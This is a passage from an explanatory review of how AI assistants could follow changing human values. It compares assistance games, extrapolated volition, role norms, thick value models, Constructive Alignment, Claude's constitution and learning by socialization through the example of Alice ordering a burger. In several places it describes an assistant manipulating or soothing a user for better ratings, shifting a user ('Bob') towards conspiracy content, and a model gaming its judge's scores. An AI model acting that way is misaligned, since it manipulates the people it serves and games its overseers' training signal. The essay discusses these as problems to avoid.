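The paper's standard settings are 0.1 for α and λ and 0.05 for *w*, which put her 0.2 / 0.005 = 40 steps behind. She would be 20 steps behind without the AI's pull, and 120 steps behind with α at 0.5. The AI's estimate always trails her by 1/λ, or 10 steps, however strong its pull, so its fit with her never gets worse. She therefore has no reason to stop using it, even as both fall further behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

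The full simulation had 1,000 people, each with a personal AI. After a sudden change in conditions, people took longer to recover when the pull was stronger. After an extreme change, those with a strong pull remained badly adapted and kept using their AI.

The effect is greater if institutions also follow people's values. Let κ be how quickly they do so. Social conditions then move at

(outside speed) / [1 + (κ/*w*)(1 + α/λ)],

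where the outside speed is how fast technology and other external forces would move them. If institutions adapt as quickly as individuals learn, so that κ equals *w*, conditions move at half the outside speed without any AI pull. At the standard settings they move at a third of it, and with α at 0.5 at a seventh. The researchers call this double stagnation.

There is also a proof that strong social ties can draw groups with different needs towards an average that suits none of them. AI plays no part in that result, because the proof assumes that conditions stay fixed, so the AI's estimate catches up with the person and stops influencing them.

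Some of the lock-in is built into the assumptions, because an AI that always pulls people towards their past preferences will slow their change. The model can therefore be used to estimate how much different factors contribute, but not to determine whether real assistants behave this way. In the chatbot experiment on moral judgements, the AI moved people to new views instead of holding them to their old ones. The model also assumes that society is moving in the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people strongly attached to their earlier values might be a safeguard if a society were abandoning human rights.

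They suggest that an AI should reduce its pull on a user who falls out of step with social conditions, and update its estimate of her more quickly. The first remedy requires the AI to know what values those conditions call for. The second works well in the model, where very fast updating brings the lag back down to nearly 20 steps. But an AI that keeps up with whatever its user currently wants is close to maximising real-time reward, the objective that led to Bob's conversion. The model can't show this danger, because its AI has nothing to gain from changing anyone.

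## What could guide AI instead of a fixed utility or reward function?

Alice once told her AI assistant to refuse her unhealthy food, but now she wants it to order her a burger. The assistant can't tell from her message why she changed her mind. She may be tired after a long day. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) observes that people often make short-term compromises but tend to return to their values over time, so one burger is weak evidence that Alice cares less about her health. She may instead have decided, after some thought, that she would rather eat out with her friends than keep to a strict diet. Or the assistant may have soothed her worries to get better ratings. Her message would be the same in all three cases, but it seems wrong for the assistant to treat them alike.

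In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They found the papers through citations of four influential ones, mostly about training on human feedback, so the sample probably overrepresents work that relies on preferences. The proposals below try to improve on this, though the first keeps the utility function.

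### A function that the AI doesn't know

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants AI to serve a person's preferences while remaining uncertain about what they are. He and Dylan Hadfield-Menell helped formalise this idea as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a score. The person's reward function determines that score, but only the person knows the function. The machine starts with a probability for each function the person might have, and updates these probabilities based on what the person says and does.

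Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the burger is worth 10 to Alice and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Ordering without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the assistant asks and Alice answers correctly, it will order only in the good case, for an expected value of 6. In general, if *U* is the unknown value of an action,

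E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0),

so letting a person who knows the answer decide is never worse than deciding for her, unless asking has a cost. For the same reason, such a machine would let her switch it off.

But people don't always answer correctly. A common model of imperfect choice, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, is Boltzmann rationality:

*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(β E[*U*(*c*)]).

Here *P*(*c*) is the probability that a person picks option *c*, and a higher β means that the person more reliably picks the best option for them. Let β be 1. If Alice cares most about health, a salad is worth 2 to her and a burger 1. If she cares most about taste, these values are reversed. Either way, she picks the better option 73% of the time. Suppose an assistant starts by assigning a 50% probability to each possibility. After she orders a salad, it assigns a 73% probability to her caring most about health.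 If she then orders a burger, that probability returns to 50%.

The assistant's confidence would also be 50% if the burger had come first. It can't tell a woman who has given up her diet from one who has just started it, because it treats both orders as evidence about a single function that she had all along. A function can therefore be static even when the AI doesn't know what it is. Kanwal and Tran object that a wide range of methods improve how an AI learns its objective but still treat the objective as fixed.

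If the function could change during the game, with recent choices given more weight, the assistant would still have to decide which function to serve when the old and new ones disagree, even if it knew both perfectly.

One advantage of assuming a fixed function is that the assistant can't raise its score by changing what Alice wants, because its model treats her wants as unchangeable. If it knows it has been soothing her, it can attribute her request to the soothing. But it will misunderstand Alice in the case where she thought things over, because it can only conclude that she wanted the burger all along or that she is making a mistake.

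Mistakes are hard to identify. Reversing the signs of both β and *U* leaves every probability in the Boltzmann model unchanged, so the choices of a woman who wants to be healthy and usually chooses well look the same as those of a woman who wants to be ill and usually chooses badly. Favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which gives more weight to choices they made after long thought. That would favour Alice's original instruction over a request she made when tired.

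### What a wiser Alice would want

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky was thinking of humanity's future, but the idea can also apply to one person's choices. For example, Alice may think a burger has 400 calories when it has 900, and she might order something else if she knew.

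Under this proposal, the AI tries to anticipate how Alice's values would change if she learned or thought more, and takes those changes into account before they happen. But she could reach different conclusions depending on what she considers first. Suppose the AI simulates her reflecting on her diet. If she reads about heart disease first, she may come to find the pleasures of eating out trivial. If she first remembers dinners with her friends, she may find the health advice joyless. By the end, both simulated Alices know the same facts and have heard the same arguments, but they want different things.

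Yudkowsky expected some of people's idealised wishes to diverge, so he proposed that the AI act only where they converge. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the proposal less useful the more those wishes differ, and nobody knows how much they would. It is also hard to see how anyone could check the result. We can't ask an idealised Alice whether the AI got her wishes right, and the real Alice's later approval is poor evidence if the AI helped cause it.

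Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find it far from clear how to put such an ideal into practice. They also argue that idealising a person avoids the question of genuine changes in values. If Alice now puts her friends first but knows no more and reasons no better than before, neither version of her is wiser.

### What a good assistant would do

Their own proposal is to align an AI system with the norms of its role. It belongs to a broader programme against what they call the preferentist approach to AI alignment, which they divide into four theses:

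| Preferentist thesis | Alternative |
|---|---|
| People's behaviour roughly maximises a utility function that represents their preferences | Model how people with limited time construct preferences from their values |
| A rational agent maximises expected utility, and AI should be designed accordingly | Build AI whose preferences are consistent only within a limited task, or AI that can reason about which preferences to have |
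| AI that serves one person should satisfy her preferences | Align it with the norms of its role |
| AI that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences | Align different systems with norms that the people affected can agree on |

The proposed replacement for the first thesis divides choice into three stages. Alice evaluates the burger and the salad separately for health, pleasure and effort. She then weighs these against one another as far as she can, in a way that depends on the situation, and finally decides. After a long day she may give more weight to effort, although she values the same things as before. An assistant that stored only her final rankings couldn't explain why they had reversed.

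A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports the fourth thesis. Suppose the people in a group share the same beliefs and have preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If an AI also satisfies the axioms, and prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the group does, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the assumptions, partly because people's preferences have gaps. They also object that adding up what people say they like can ignore legitimate claims. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that could reproduce copyrighted stories, but one could still give the copyright holders a veto.

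For an assistant like Alice's, they recommend the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what she wants, and it leaves hard choices to her. It recognises that her values can take priority over a momentary request. It also lets those values develop without manipulating her, and it respects other people. When Alice is tired, it would probably mention her earlier instruction first. The right behaviour depends on the role, since a waiter who brought up her diet would be intrusive, while a dietitian who kept quiet would be failing at the job.

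Under this ideal, a good assistant allows acceptable changes in a person's values and avoids causing unacceptable ones. The main objection is that someone still has to decide which changes are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that this isn't obvious and expect society to work it out collectively. But doctors and teachers also influence what people want, and their professions developed norms for this without a complete theory of how values should change.

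They argue that developers already align chatbots with role norms without describing it that way. People who compare two answers for a developer usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful. They may not want either answer for themselves, so their preferences are evidence about a standard. Their account of current practice is persuasive, but the paper is a conceptual review and does not test the programme.

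### The reasons behind the request

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI needs "thick" models of value. Philosophers call a concept such as kindness thick because it both describes and praises an action. "Preferred" is thin because it means only that one option ranks above another. A thick model restricts what can count as a value, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence without determining what people say. For instance, it might exclude wealth because wealth is only a means to other things.

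In one example, a user tells an assistant that she is interested in healthy living. The assistant asks what she cares about rather than simply trying to improve her test results. She may turn out to value vitality and the joy of physical activity.

Thick models are also meant to distinguish a change in values that a person would endorse from drift. A new value can be an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in an old one, or if it explains how to choose between two values that conflict. When honesty and tact conflict, for example, respect for the other person can explain which should come first. The Alice who thought it over might say that her strict diet had kept her from her friends, and that she still wants to look after herself but in a way that leaves room for them, which would correct an omission in her old value.

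People are good at inventing reasons, which weakens this test. The tired Alice could tell the same story to get her burger, and the soothed Alice might have learned it from the assistant.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports a trial of a related method. It defines values as criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be open and intimate, but only intimacy is a value in this sense, because being open is merely instrumental. A chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI should answer three divisive questions, one of them from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It summarised on a card what each person thought the AI should pay attention to. Participants then judged which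 of two cards was wiser in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph".

89.1% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest, which is impressive for such divisive questions. But Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work, so the trial doesn't show that this would make an AI behave better. Participants also said that they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, though the interview may have either uncovered their values or helped to construct them. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that it is hard to tell what users really want from what they merely accept when an AI suggests it, and the same problem could arise with an AI interviewer. They also describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

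### Limits on how far the AI may move her

Kanwal and Tran start from the assumption that an AI will influence its users' preferences whatever it does, and try to limit that influence. Their framework, Constructive Alignment, has five variables at each time *t*:

- *x*, the state of the world
- θ, the person's preferences, from momentary wants to abstract values
- *b*, her beliefs about the world
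- *a*, the AI's action
- *m*, the way the system presents information and options.

Together, these determine the probabilities of the next *x*, θ and *b*. Unlike a DR-MDP, the framework separates beliefs from preferences, so Alice can learn how many calories a burger has without this counting as a change in what she values. It also separates the AI's recommendations from its designers' decisions, such as whether a food app opens with pictures of burgers.

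The AI tries to maximise an estimate of the person's wellbeing over the whole course of events, but it may use only policies that meet certain constraints. Conflict between the layers of her preferences has to stay below a limit, and so does her dissatisfaction when she looks back at the end. Her preferences must not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline policy. Errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences must not be expected to grow. The AI should also keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants, though this requirement is stated without a formula.

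The requirement that she be satisfied at the end would not protect Bob, who was happy with conspiracy content once the AI had converted him. The limit on influence has to do that. Let Δ*ₜ* be the distance at time *t* between the preferences one would expect her to have with the AI and under the baseline. The limit is

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ*_T* ≤ *B*, and Δ*ₜ* ≤ δ at every step.

Kanwal and Tran want *B* to limit the total change and δ to limit its speed, but the formula doesn't quite do either. Δ*ₜ* measures how far Alice is from the baseline, but they treat it as how far she moved in that step. Suppose the assistant gets Alice to like vegetables a little more, which puts her 0.1 away from the baseline permanently. This adds 0.1 at every step and uses up a budget of 5 after 50 steps, although nothing has changed since the first. And δ limits how far she can ever get from the baseline, however slowly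 she moves. Measuring the change in her distance from one step to the next would come closer to what they intend.

Choosing the baseline is a deeper problem. If Alice would have lived on fast food without the assistant, helping her eat well counts as influence and uses up the budget. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline without any intervention is unsuitable for cases such as addiction, and they suggest a human tutor as the baseline for an AI that teaches. They don't claim that their framework avoids moral decisions, but they argue that it makes them explicit, whereas other designs hide them. They present the framework as a sketch, report no experiments, and leave open how to measure distances and where to set the limits.

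### Principles in prose

A developer can also describe in ordinary language how its AI should behave. Anthropic's previous constitution for its Claude models was a list of separate principles. The new one, published in January 2026, mostly explains the reasons for the principles, because the company thinks a model that understands the reasons will handle unforeseen situations better.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) asks Claude to consider what users want right now, their deeper goals, their unstated standards, their long-term wellbeing, and their right to make decisions about their own lives. These considerations conflict in Alice's case, and the constitution has no formula for weighing them. In a similar case about computer code, it tells Claude to voice its concerns but respect the user's wishes, so Claude would probably mention Alice's diet and then order the burger. The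 constitution also opposes flattery and any reliance on Claude that isn't in the person's genuine interest, which gives Claude reason not to soothe her in the first place.

Claude uses the constitution to produce training data. Anthropic says this data includes conversations where the constitution might be relevant, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement how the rankings become a training signal. Klingefjord and colleagues describe the company's earlier method, Constitutional AI, in which a language model used the principles to compare answers and developers used the comparisons for further training.

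One common way to use comparisons is to train a reward model. If it gives two answers scores of *r*₁ and *r*₂, the chance that a judge prefers the first is usually taken to be

1 / (1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁)).

If judges prefer a reminder followed by an order to a flat refusal 88% of the time, the reward model scores that response about 2 points higher than the refusal, and training makes the AI more likely to give it. Other methods train the AI directly on the comparisons or train it to imitate good responses. These methods have no separate reward model, but they still minimise a number, such as one that rises as the AI becomes less likely to produce the example it should imitate.

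Training a model on written principles still uses a numerical score, but the score need not represent a fixed set of Alice's preferences. It rates an answer in the context of a conversation, so an answer that takes account of her change of mind can score highest. However, a model may learn to get high scores from the judge without learning the principles.

Critics usually object that prose leaves too much open. Edelman and colleagues imagine a student who asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam. An AI told to be helpful could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts. They wrote this before the new constitution, whose explanations give a model more guidance. But no explanation lets anyone prove in advance how a model will behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior doesn't always match the constitution and says it will be open about the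 differences.

Askell and Carlsmith expect to revise the constitution and say that parts of it may come to look deeply wrong. Revision lets Anthropic correct its own mistakes, but when a particular user such as Alice changes, the model has to respond to her under the current text. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi points out that earlier versions will remain scattered through later models' training data, so those models will learn that Anthropic changed the constitution.

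### Learning the trade-off from experience

The developer could also let the agent learn the trade-off. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies an agent that has both a task and a rule of conduct. For each kind of situation, the agent tracks how often its environment rewards each. Many copies of the agent face the same situation together, and only those that take the rewarded action get copied again.

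Suppose people reward the assistant for ordering the burger in 80% of such situations and for reminding the user of her diet in the other 20%. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of the copies order and 20% remind. This is an odd way to serve Alice, because an assistant that follows the mixture gives the rewarded response only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while one that always orders does so 80% of the time. The mixture is better for the population because copies that guess wrong disappear, so if they all guessed alike, one mistake would wipe them out. A company doesn't have to eliminate every assistant that guesses wrong.

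Such an agent can follow changes in what people reward, but only slowly. Suppose people have rewarded the rule 90 times and the task 10 times, so that the agent obeys the rule 90% of the time. If later training rewards only the task, it takes 80 rounds before the agent obeys the rule only half the time. If the original numbers were 900 and 100, it takes 800 rounds. Brennan and colleagues value this persistence as protection against bad training, but it also makes the agent slow to follow people whose standards have changed for good reasons. Brennan and colleagues ran their experiments with small neural networks and don't claim that language models work the same way.

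### Three Alices, six answers

The main proposals lead to different answers for the three Alices. The table shows what each proposal seems to imply, though its supporters might disagree with some entries.

| | Tired | Thought it over | Soothed by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game with a fixed function | Ask her, and treat her answer as a clue | Assume she always wanted this, or is mistaken | Discount the request, if the AI allows for its own influence |
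| Extrapolated wishes | Do what a rested, informed Alice would want | Order if further thought wouldn't change her mind again | Unclear, because the result may depend on which Alice the AI starts from |
| Norms of a good assistant | Remind her, then let her decide | Order | Stop soothing her and tell her about it |
| Thick model of her values | Ask what matters to her tonight | Order if the new value improves on the old one | Treat the change as drift |
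| Constructive Alignment | Order, since one burger hardly changes her | Order, since the assistant didn't cause the change | Rule out the soothing if it exceeds the limits |
| Claude's constitution | Mention the diet, then respect her decision | Order | Avoid the soothing in the first place |

The case of the tired Alice is harder than it looks in the table, because she had asked the assistant to refuse. Her earlier instruction was a precommitment, like the Russian nobleman's document, and an assistant that reminds her of it and then orders the burger has not honored it. Respect for her autonomy doesn't determine which instruction to follow, since she gave both. One could argue that a good assistant keeps such promises, or that a person may always release an assistant from a promise about her own dinner.

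Alice could have made this easier by saying at the start what should count as a real change of mind. For example, she could have told the assistant to drop the diet only if she repeated the request the next morning, after breakfast. That would let the assistant distinguish the tired Alice from the one who had thought it over, and it would fit with any of the six proposals. It wouldn't help the soothed Alice, who would make the same request in the morning.
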